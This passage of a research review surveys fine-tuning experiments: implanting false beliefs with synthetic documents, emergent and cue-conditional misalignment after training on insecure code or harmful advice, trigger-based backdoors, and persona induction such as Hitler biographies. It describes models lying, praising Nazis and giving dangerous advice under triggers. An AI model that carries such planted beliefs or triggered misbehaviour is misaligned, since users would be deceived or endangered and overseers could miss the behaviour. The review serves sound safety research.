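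Making a fact less prominent may also make a model less likely to use it. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that models at the AI safety organization Apollo Research recalled implanted facts when asked directly but ignored them in tasks where they should have mattered. To make the facts come up more readily, they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web text. They also had some success with documents closer to the test. For a test that involves rewriting TypeScript code, for instance, they suggest documents about what European regulators require of TypeScript services instead of documents about regulators' general preferences.

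These practical tips don't come from a controlled comparison, but they point to a limit in how Slocum and colleagues measured generality. Their percentages leave out ambiguous responses, so smart-oven code that specified no temperature would be excluded rather than counted as a failure to use the fact. A high score therefore shows which claim the model favored when one of them came up, but less about how often it used the claim unprompted.

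### Variety, quantity and credibility

Slocum and colleagues kept the total number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Greater variety hardly changed models' answers to direct questions, but it made them use the claim far more in practical tasks, causal reasoning and rough estimates. O'Neill and colleagues saw a similar difference between repeated and varied examples of a single fact.

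To test the effect of document count, they trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or between one and five million tokens. For the more plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents worked nearly as well as using many different ones. For one egregious claim, however, the model answered 80% of open questions falsely after seeing 40,000 documents once, but only 50% after seeing 2,000 documents about 20 times each.

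The apparent credibility of the documents made little difference. Belief was about the same whether the documents attributed the information to well-known people and institutions, used believable invented ones, or left out all such names. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but that revision also changed much more of the text. It helped most when the documents agreed with the original description and stated the claim clearly.

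Slocum and colleagues put a notice above every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious claims but barely affected belief in the others. When asked, the original model could easily tell from the notices that the documents were untrustworthy, but it still absorbed false claims when trained on them.

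The experimenters did prevent belief in a false claim by training a model on chats whose system prompt gave the false account, stated that it was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role, not how it answers normally. A similar instruction above documents instead of chats reduced belief but did not eliminate it. A training context can therefore confine a false fact, much as some prompts confine harmful behavior, but a meaningless tag alone does not.

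### Tags that mark reliable and unreliable definitions

A tag can also affect how well a model absorbs a fact. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were random strings, so a model could learn only from training that one marked reliable definitions and the other unreliable ones.

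In the first stage, Pythia-2.8B trained on about 1,000 reliable definitions and about 1,000 unreliable ones, together with questions and answers that used the aliases. If a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If the definition was unreliable, the answers fitted someone else. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them.

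When the experimenters then asked about the new aliases without either tag, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 training runs, and larger when they asked directly for the person's name. Training losses on the two kinds of definition were almost identical, so two facts can be memorized equally well and still differ in how much they affect later answers.

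The effect also depended on word order. Models mostly absorbed the definitions only if the name came last, as the reversal curse would predict.

Unlike the tag in the cake documents, this tag changed what the model learned from a definition, and the effect appeared in questions that contained no tag. A linear classifier given the model's activations on a question could not tell which tag had accompanied the definition, which is evidence against the explanation that the model stored the tag with each definition and used it when answering.

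Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose instead that the first stage changed the direction of later updates. They compared the gradient for a definition $D$ with the gradient for a question and answer $Q$ about the same alias:

$$\rho = \frac{\nabla L(D) \cdot \nabla L(Q)}{\lVert \nabla L(D) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla L(Q) \rVert}$$

A larger $\rho$ means that a training step on the definition improves the answer more. After the first stage, $\rho$ was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of them. Larger batches of training examples weakened the effect, as the experimenters expected, but they also lowered accuracy generally, so this result is hard to interpret.

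When the experimenters introduced a third tag in the second stage, the model could name the people behind the new aliases better after this tag than after the reliable one, so we can't conclude that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. The experimenters have no explanation for this result, and the order reversed when they trained on both stages' data together.

Two differences may explain why the tag mattered in the alias experiment but credibility hardly mattered in the cake documents. In the alias experiment, the tag predicted over many examples whether a definition would help the model answer questions, whereas nothing in the cake fine-tuning linked a famous institution or a warning to whether the information was useful. Each alias also had only one short definition, while 40,000 cake documents may produce so strong a belief that the apparent quality of the source adds little.

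### Thousands of facts, each stated in a tag

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a tag in its system prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and trained Qwen3-8B to produce each document after a prompt with the matching fact in the tag. As in the cake experiment, the loss covered only the document.

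They put facts that had not appeared in training into the model's prompt and tested whether it would treat them as its own knowledge. A response counted toward the belief rate only if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, so each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts added about 0.1. More documents about the same facts helped much less. In a separate experiment with 40 facts, 500 documents per fact brought the rate to 0.32. That is twice as many documents as in the run with 100 facts, although the two runs also differed in other ways.

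None of the test facts was in the training data, so the models had learned a disposition to treat the contents of the tag as known, and it spread to new facts. Variety helped this disposition spread, as it helped models reason with the claim about cakes. The disposition also extended to facts from other sources. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

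Part of the improvement came from the model mentioning the fact's source less often. The original model often went along with the tagged fact but almost always mentioned where it came from, which the belief rate counts as failure. The larger Qwen3.6-27B still usually cited the prompt after training. It acted on about 90% of new facts, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

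The belief was also weaker under challenge than belief from training on a single fact. If the tagged fact was that New York is the capital of Canada, for example, a user might ask why official sources list Ottawa. On such questions, the false belief held up better in models trained on documents about one fact, in every category of plausibility. In another test, the user disputed the model's answer twice. The model trained on many facts still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single fact resisted better. Beliefs in egregious facts and in events after the model's training data were again the least secure.

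They also looked for signs that the model internally represented the facts as false. Their method translates activations in the middle layers into likely words and counts how many of the top ten express falsity. Immediately after a false fact in the tag, this count averaged 0.53 in the original model and 0.01 in the trained model, about the same as for true facts. However, the count did not predict which facts the trained model would defend when users disputed them, so a model can apparently stop representing a claim as false and still abandon it when challenged.

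### What happens without the tag

Whether models accepted these facts only when the prompt contained the tag depended on the rest of the training data. When Sutradhar and Roger trained only on documents, the models accepted false facts at a rate of 0.56 with no tag in the prompt. At higher learning rates, the figure rose to 0.67 and 0.77.

To prevent this, they added ordinary instructions answered by the original model, in which the tag was missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant fact. In the tests they used to choose the final learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest of three rates, but rose at two and four times that rate.

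The paper does not specify whether the questions without a tag were about facts from training or new ones, which affects how to interpret the leakage. If the facts came from training, the model had stored them in its weights and could use them without the tag. If they were new, the model could not have learned them and must have become more willing to accept false claims in general.

The tag's content might help to keep a fact out of the weights. When the prompt already states the fact, the model can use the prompt to predict much of the document, so storing the fact in the weights improves its predictions less. But the tag's content is not enough, since training on documents alone still caused leakage. Slocum and colleagues' longer warnings also summarized the false account before each document, and models still came to believe the plausible claims. The added chats may matter more because,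 unlike the web texts in the cake experiment, they directly train the model to answer as before when the tag is absent.

Training a model on a single false fact can also make it more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real, even names unrelated to that fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including a mineral called orrenite and other inventions that appeared in none of the training documents. The original model gave these inventions an average probability of 0.008 of being real. The average rose to 0.343 in 25 models each trained on 10,000 untagged documents about one false fact, compared with 0.116 in the model trained on many tagged facts. The single-fact models' confidence in real things hardly changed, and they still easily recognized famous fictional places and companies as fictional.

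## Unsafe advice and other dispositions under similar tests

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behavior on subjects the examples don't cover. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model shows broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original finding, by some of the same researchers. They fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user, and it then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking a model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having a judge model mark the misaligned answers.

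This looks like a different kind of learning from that of a model that gives the right capital after "is" but not after a colon. But a list of shocking answers doesn't show how much of the trained behavior carries over, or under which prompts.

### Rates inside and outside the trained domain

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues measured the spread of two dispositions, giving unsafe advice and flattering the user. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one subject at a time. For unsafe advice, they trained the models on medicine or extreme sports and also tested them on cooking, home repair, computer security and social problems. One training answer about skateboarding recommends starting with the biggest stairs and skipping protective gear. For flattery, they trained the models on legal or medical questions and also tested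 them on finance, security and sports.

The researchers repeated the training with learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². For the largest model, they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it and other settings. Some of the models had barely learned the behavior, while others showed it in up to 98% of their answers on the trained subject.

Each trained model therefore has two rates, $p_{\rm in}$ on the trained subject and $p_{\rm out}$ on another. To compare them, the researchers converted both to probits. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$. The probit of a rate $p$, written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, is the $z$ for which $\Phi(z) = p$. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1 and 97.7% has a probit of about 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% is about as large on this scale as a rise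 from 50% to 84%. A small correction keeps the probits of 0% and 100% finite.

In these units, the models lay close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\rm out}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\rm in})$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the probit of the outside rate when the inside rate is 50%, and the slope $\beta$ is how fast the outside rate rises with the inside rate. For unsafe advice, the slopes were about 0.56 to 0.70 when the researchers trained the whole model, and the line explained roughly 90 to 97% of the variation. For flattery, the line was close to $p_{\rm out} = p_{\rm in}$, so models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the trained one.

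To see what a slope of 0.6 means, suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to half of all medical questions and to 20% of questions about home repair. (The 20% is an assumption for illustration.) The intercept is then $\Phi^{-1}(0.20) \approx -0.84$, and the line predicts these rates for models that learned the behavior more or less strongly:

| Unsafe medical answers | Probit | Predicted probit for home repair | Unsafe home-repair answers |
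|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.44 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.84 | 20% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.24 | 41% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.36 | 64% |

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly raised or lowered unsafe advice about medicine and home repair together. Models trained more gently gave less unsafe advice about home repair, but also less about medicine. The rank of a LoRA adapter also had little effect on the relationship between the two.

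A similar plot for facts could show accuracy on another request form against accuracy on the trained one. Jang and colleagues tracked both during training. As their statement-only model learned the new capitals, its score rose on the trained sentence but not on the list form, so its line would be nearly flat. The five-form model's two scores rose together, so its line would be close to the diagonal, where the scores are equal. Facts can follow the same pattern as flattery if the model has been trained on the right forms beforehand.

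The lines for dispositions are less reliable for a model that the researchers did not use to fit them. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the fifth. The median share of variation explained was 94% for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for each. In 7 of 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than simply predicting the left-out model's average. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B, trained on sports and tested on cooking, where the error was 14.3 points. (Such scores can look especially bad when the rates to be predicted hardly vary.)

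The line also holds only for a given pair of subjects, and it doesn't show which other traits will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (rank correlation 0.05). The best methods, which compared the model's activations when it applied each value, reached 0.45. Mehri and Schütze likewise found that a model's representations before fine-tuning predicted which facts it would extend to new cases, and their predictions were much more accurate.

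### Early and late layers

Only the choice of which layers to train clearly changed the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three adjacent layers at a time and froze the rest. Slopes were 0.63 to 0.79 for the first three layers and 0.37 to 0.55 for the last three. In the home-repair example, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 97.7% of the time would give unsafe home-repair answers 71% of the time at a slope of 0.7 and 52% at a slope of 0.45.

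Comparing slopes alone can mislead because the two lines may also have different intercepts. The researchers therefore paired models trained in the bottom layers with models trained in the top layers when their rates of unsafe advice on the trained subject were within two percentage points of each other. In 1,450 comparisons on other subjects, the top-layer models gave unsafe advice less often in 63% of cases, and the median difference was only 2 points. Many of these models had hardly learned the behavior, so there was little to spread. Where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the trained subject, the top-layer models gave it less often on other subjects in 94% of comparisons, and the median difference was 28 points. Most of the pairs came from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B.

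Feng and colleagues froze different layers and found that where a model stores a new fact also matters. No one has yet explained the effect for unsafe advice. Adding an "unsafe" direction to a model's activations works best in the middle layers, and the slopes under this treatment show no consistent trend with depth.

The researchers also tried a task with reference answers, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They tested the model on other kinds of text and other languages. Most results again fell near a line in probit units, and early layers again gave steeper slopes. The pattern is therefore not specific to dispositions or caused by the use of judge models. But finding an answer in a supplied passage is a skill, and the experiment did not test whether the model could recall a fact from its weights.

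### Misalignment that returns with the training context

All these tests changed the subject and kept the setting, in which a user asks an assistant for advice. Dubiński and colleagues changed the setting. They studied ways of reducing emergent misalignment that seem to work on the usual eight questions, then altered the questions to resemble the harmful training data:

| Training | Cue added at test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
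|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them for fish and poisonous (GPT-4o) | Mention of the sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

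Even a slight cue could bring out misaligned answers. The model trained on recipes gave none when asked about making a quick buck, but adding "in the maritime industry" to the question raised the rate to 4.3%. In the second row, even models trained on 90% insecure code seemed almost entirely aligned without the coding instruction. In the third row, later training on harmless chats removed nearly all the misalignment, with or without the cue. The fourth result did not clearly hold for GPT-4o, whose rate with the teaching note was only 0.3%.

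Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's behavior everywhere and also teaches it tendencies that depend on features of the training context. Both changes reduce the training loss. Mixing in harmless data removes much of the general shift but may not remove the context-dependent tendencies. Training on insecure code alone produces both. GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked coding.

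Misalignment that depended on a cue was still broad. With the Python instruction in place, models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A disposition can therefore spread easily across subjects and still depend heavily on the format of the request. The models trained on invented capitals also failed when the format changed.

Some prompts triggered bad behavior although nobody had designed them to. In inoculation prompting, developers start every harmful training example with an instruction to behave badly and remove the instruction after training, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These harmless prompts had no such effect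 on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

The rate of misaligned answers depended on how the training data was written. GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the training prompt when another model had written the data, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written it. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% without written reasoning in the training data and 3.1% with it. These were all small supervised experiments, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

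### Triggers without any harmless examples

Contrast between harmless and harmful examples might be what teaches a model to confine bad behavior to a cue. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by leaving out harmless examples altogether. Every training example was a request for medical advice with a harmful answer. Each request ended with an instruction to respond only within start and end tags, and each answer followed the instruction. The models then answered the usual eight questions with and without it:

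| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The same kind of data had produced rates of 9.5 to 23.5% when training did not include the trigger. Adding harmless medical examples without tags made little difference: rates were 0.2 to 0.5% without the instruction and 11.8 to 21.8% with it. These examples were therefore unnecessary in this experiment. The models may already have had a contrast to the harmful data, since all three had learned to behave as ordinary assistants before the harmful fine-tuning.

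The subject of the advice also affected the result:

| Model | Financial advice, without trigger | Financial advice, with trigger | Sports advice, without trigger | Sports advice, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.00% | 2.50% | 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.50% | 2.50% | 26.25% |

Saxena proposes that risky financial advice leaks more because ideas such as investment and risk come up throughout general knowledge, while extreme sports are a more self-contained subject. Three subjects are too few to test this explanation, and medical advice leaked least even though medicine also comes up widely.

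Rewording the trigger did not remove its effect. In Qwen, the original instruction gave 21.8% misaligned answers in this test, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. In a second version, the instruction told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and replacing "looks" with "quacks" raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of the trigger. But the paraphrases all named the same two tags, and the other duck phrases all ended in "a duck". A model that follows any of these instructions therefore starts its answer much as the training answers started, which may be enough to make it continue as it was trained to. Separating meaning from wording would require a trigger with the same meaning as the original but none of its words.

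*Conditional misalignment* gives some reason to suspect that wording affects when a trained behavior appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained models under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A prompt that forbade unexpected characters could also set off the trained behavior, as could prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Similarly, success with the invented capitals depended mainly on how many of the final words matched the training sentence.

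The disposition depended largely on its cue, whereas models kept asserting the false claim about cakes without the document tag that had accompanied it in training. But that tag was a meaningless label excluded from the loss, while Saxena's trigger was an instruction that shaped the answers. The cake documents were also far more numerous and varied. And because the eight questions are general, they don't show whether the models still gave bad *medical* advice without the trigger.

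### Results that change between pretraining checkpoints

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested facts and dispositions on the same models, using checkpoints (saved copies) from many points in the pretraining of OLMo 3, a family of open models. To test facts, they fine-tuned checkpoints on the outputs of an unnamed function or the distances to an unnamed city, as in *Connecting the Dots*, and asked what the function or city was. To test dispositions, they separately fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code and measured the probability of misaligned answers on other subjects.

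Both kinds of generalization varied between checkpoints. One checkpoint might infer the hidden city while a nearby one failed, even though the model's general performance was stable. Training on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly less misaligned than before.

The researchers saw equally sudden changes without fine-tuning. In one test, the prompt contained worked sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Ordinary noise in training doesn't seem to be the cause, because averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them, and a single further training step hardly changed the results.

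Wen and colleagues conjecture that both fine-tuning results depend on representations the model already has. The model can name the city only if it connects the training data to its existing representation of a place, and it becomes broadly misaligned only if it connects insecure code to an existing representation of bad character. Both results would be unstable if pretraining sometimes disrupted these representations and later restored them. This conjecture is close to the fixed-vector explanation of City 50337, and it would give latent facts and dispositions a common basis.

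The evidence for a common basis is thin, however, because two results can both be unstable for unrelated reasons. The researchers don't report whether the checkpoints that inferred cities were also the ones that became misaligned. In their prompting tests, even two sets of film reviews with reversed labels correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints. The instability is a more immediate problem for anyone comparing a fact with a disposition in a single model, because another checkpoint might give a different result.

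### Unequal tests

The experiment on invented capitals and the one on unsafe medical advice differ in at least four ways that could make the disposition seem to spread further:

| | Invented capitals | Unsafe medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Successful response | One name, ranked against 2,000 candidates | Any answer that the judge finds unsafe |
| Training | One sentence pattern, about eleven times per capital | About 2,000 different questions and answers |
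| Before fine-tuning | The model can't know the answer | The model has read plenty of bad advice |
| Change at test | Wording and format | Subject |

The number of responses that would count as success matters even if training has the same effect on facts and dispositions. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the target response by 50 in an unfamiliar context. A model that gave unsafe answers 1% of the time before training would then give them about 34% of the time. A model that named the right capital one time in 2,000 would then name it about 2.4% of the time. The first result would look like broad generalization and the second like a failure to generalize.

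This argument applies to sampled answers and is weaker for rankings. If all 2,000 capitals were equally likely at first, a fiftyfold increase would put the right one at the top, and Jang and colleagues would count it as correct. On their ranking measure, the statement-only model still did much worse than the five-form model on the list form. For the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues found no increase at all in the probability of the right name. The need to produce one exact name therefore can't explain either failure, although it may exaggerate smaller differences between facts and dispositions.

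How far a disposition appears to spread depends heavily on the judge's standard. Mukherjee and colleagues graded 547,156 answers about medicine and home repair under two sets of instructions. Under their own instructions, the judge rated 25.4% of the answers unsafe. Under the instructions from the original work on emergent misalignment, it rated 4.3% of the same answers misaligned. Those instructions have the judge score alignment and coherence, and only low alignment scores count as misaligned. In matched comparisons of models trained on bad and good medical advice, the rates of such answers to home-repair questions differed by 34 to 96 percentage points under the first standard and by at most 10 under the second.

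But the stricter standard also lowered the rates on the trained subject, and the relationship between the two rates stayed roughly linear, with similar slopes. So the choice of standard affects how common the behavior seems much more than how it spreads relative to its strength in training. Fact tests would also need to compare scores on new request forms with scores on the trained form. A score of 4% on a new form indicates much less spread if the model scores 99% on the trained form than if it scores 10%.

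Training variety is harder to correct for. Picking one capital from 2,000 takes about 11 bits ($\log_2 2{,}000 \approx 11$), so the capitals of 1,000 countries take about 11,000 bits. Whether to give unsafe advice is closer to a single bit, and all of the roughly 2,000 differently worded examples push the model toward the same choice. Those examples have little in common except the disposition. The examples for a capital share a sentence as well as a fact, so the model can fit them all by learning to complete that sentence. When researchers taught a single claim through thousands of varied documents, as with the cakes, models used it in code and cost estimates that looked nothing like the training text.

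Dispositions and facts also differ in what the model has learned before fine-tuning. It has already learned what bad advice sounds like, and the right prompt can often elicit it, but it cannot have learned the capital of an invented country. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that prior associations also affect how well a cue can limit a disposition to prompts containing that cue. Inoculation prompts may work less well when the model already strongly associates the trained behavior with misalignment, as it presumably does with a Nazi persona. The three cases they compare fit this pattern, but the cases also differ in other ways.

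Finally, the experiments differ in what they change between training and test. When a model is trained on medical advice and tested on home repair, the topic changes, but a user still asks for advice and the model still writes a paragraph in reply. A model trained on "The capital of X is" and tested on "- Capital of X:" gets the same subject in a new format. A fairer comparison with this second case would test the disposition in a new format too. In tests by Saxena and by Dubiński and colleagues that did this, misalignment often fell from around 20% to almost nothing.

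### A fact and a disposition under one cue

A direct comparison would require training a model on a fact and a disposition in the same examples, under the same cue, and then testing for both without the cue. No published experiment seems to have done this, though several have come close.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trained pairs of traits in this way. In each of six setups, most examples showed both a desired and an undesired trait, such as writing in French and writing in capitals, or adding historical context and giving dangerous sports advice. Standard inoculation put one prompt, which asked only for the undesired trait, above every example. When the researchers removed that prompt, the desired trait became weaker too. Their improved method took a small set of examples that showed only the desired trait (5% of the data), repeated them until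 they made up a quarter of the training, and put varied prompts above them. Without the original prompt, the model then kept more of the desired trait and showed less of the undesired one.

This shows that two traits can both come to depend on the same cue, and that the rest of the training data can weaken that dependence for one of them. However, all the traits were styles or behaviors, including "historical context", which meant a habit of adding background, whatever the facts were. Replacing one trait in each pair with an invented fact would provide the missing test of whether facts and dispositions differ.

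The experiment by Dubiński and colleagues with the roleplaying prompt measured something closer to a fact. GPT-4.1 trained on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples, and the researchers tested both what name it gave and how often it was misaligned. The questions always included a formatting instruction from the biographical examples:

| Training and test | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
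|---|---|---|
| No roleplaying prompt in training or test | 31% | 11% |
| Prompt in training only | At most 1% in seven of ten models | 6% |
| Prompt in training and test | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Whether the model gave the name depended almost entirely on the prompt, while removing the prompt only halved the rate of misaligned answers. The fact therefore appeared more tied to its cue than the disposition was, but misaligned answers were rare even with the prompt, and the two tests again differed. The test for the fact asked one question and looked for one name, while the test for misalignment used eight open questions and a judge. It is also debatable whether claiming to be Hitler is a fact the model learned or part of the character it adopted. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different training prompt suppressed the name in every run unless the test prompt was very similar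 to it.

Results from the tagged documents about false claims suggest the opposite. Without the tag, belief in a claim persisted more than the habit of bringing it up, which is a disposition. But the experimenters had chosen the training data to weaken only the habit.

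## Facts that change behavior and behavior that yields self-description

Training a model on a fact can change how it behaves, and training it on a behavior can lead it to state a fact about itself. In the clearest cases, the training data contain only the fact or only the behavior, and the model produces the other.

### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and Llama models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which always replies in German. The training data contained no examples of these chatbots' replies. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to answer as that chatbot would, without reasoning in writing first.

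After training on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the model performed the right task 17% of the time. They had checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the task.

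They also tried adding examples of replies from three other chatbots, which could teach the model that descriptions predict behavior. Without rewordings, these examples had no effect. With both, GPT-3 averaged about 37% under one test prompt, but the average hides large differences:

| Chatbot | Described behavior | GPT-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% |
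| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Narwhal | Names the sentiment of the input | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

Quokka's behavior requires only a memorized phrase, while Raccoon's requires the model to apply the description to a new word each time. GPT-3's average also varied with the wording of the test prompt, from 5% to 42% across seven prompts.

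GPT-3 did better on Pangolin in a version that should have been harder, where the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant" and separate training documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The best overall score was 9%, but under one prompt GPT-3 answered most of the questions in German. That prompt shared no keywords with the description of Pangolin's behavior, so the model must have connected the description with the document about Latent.

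Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked in unfamiliar ways, but they were much worse at acting on them. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues' models recited facts about Zorvathine without using them.

A description can also affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever replies earn a high reward. The model had to write film reviews as Pangolin, and the reward for a reply $y$ was

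$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

Sentiment ranged from 0 to 1, and the second term added 10 points for a reply in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 updates, the model replied in German 88% of the time. A control model, whose training data had left out Pangolin, did not learn to reply in German and learned only to write more positive reviews. Presumably the description of Pangolin made an occasional German reply likely enough for the reward to reinforce it. After this training, the first model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

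### Old bird names and harmless biography

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on narrow data that suggested a period or a person without naming it. One dataset consisted of outdated bird names. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model trained on it responded as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even when the subject had nothing to do with birds.

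Another dataset contained harmless biographical answers that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of these answers. When asked about its identity, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five. The rate was much lower in Dubiński and colleagues' similar experiment, which mixed in ordinary examples.

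Each answer fits many people, but few people fit all of them. Berczi and colleagues describe the process as Bayesian updating. Let $H$ be Hitler, $A$ the usual assistant, and $f_1, \dots, f_k$ the answers. If the answers count as independent evidence, then

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid f_1, \dots, f_k)}{P(A \mid f_1, \dots, f_k)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(A)} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{P(f_i \mid H)}{P(f_i \mid A)}$$

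Suppose the odds of Hitler start at one to a million and each answer multiplies them by ten. The odds are even after six answers and a thousand to one after nine, so the change looks sudden although the evidence builds steadily.

The researchers found such a curve by putting the answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as Hitler at around six facts and did so almost every time by 15. Its average alignment score on 38 varied questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100, even though facts such as favorite music and daily habits have no bearing on ethics. The S-shaped curve only weakly supports the Bayesian account, since many other processes also produce one.

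A formatting cue can confine the effect. Berczi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Hitler's answers with tags around them, alongside ordinary answers without tags. The model then identified itself as Hitler 60% of the time when the tags were present. Adding contrary answers to the prompt, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", lowered the rate to 0% if those answers had tags but raised it to 72% if they didn't, perhaps because untagged answers confirmed that untagged text belongs to the ordinary assistant. When the researchers put both kinds of answer in a prompt and swapped which kind had the tags, the model's behavior swapped too, so the tags, not the subject matter, separated the two characters.

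A cue can also change a model's behavior through what the model already knows. The Terminator is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. With examples from the films in its prompt, GPT-4.1 gave villainous answers in up to 70 to 79% of cases when the question included the date 1984, and in 2 to 8% when it included 1995.

Bird names had essentially no such effect when given in the prompt, even with 90 examples, and neither did two datasets about German cities and Israeli dishes. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt has to point to a coherent character that the model knows well. But fine-tuning on bird names does produce the effect, so such a character isn't always necessary. City 50337 showed a similar contrast between fine-tuning and prompting.

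### Favorite teams and political views

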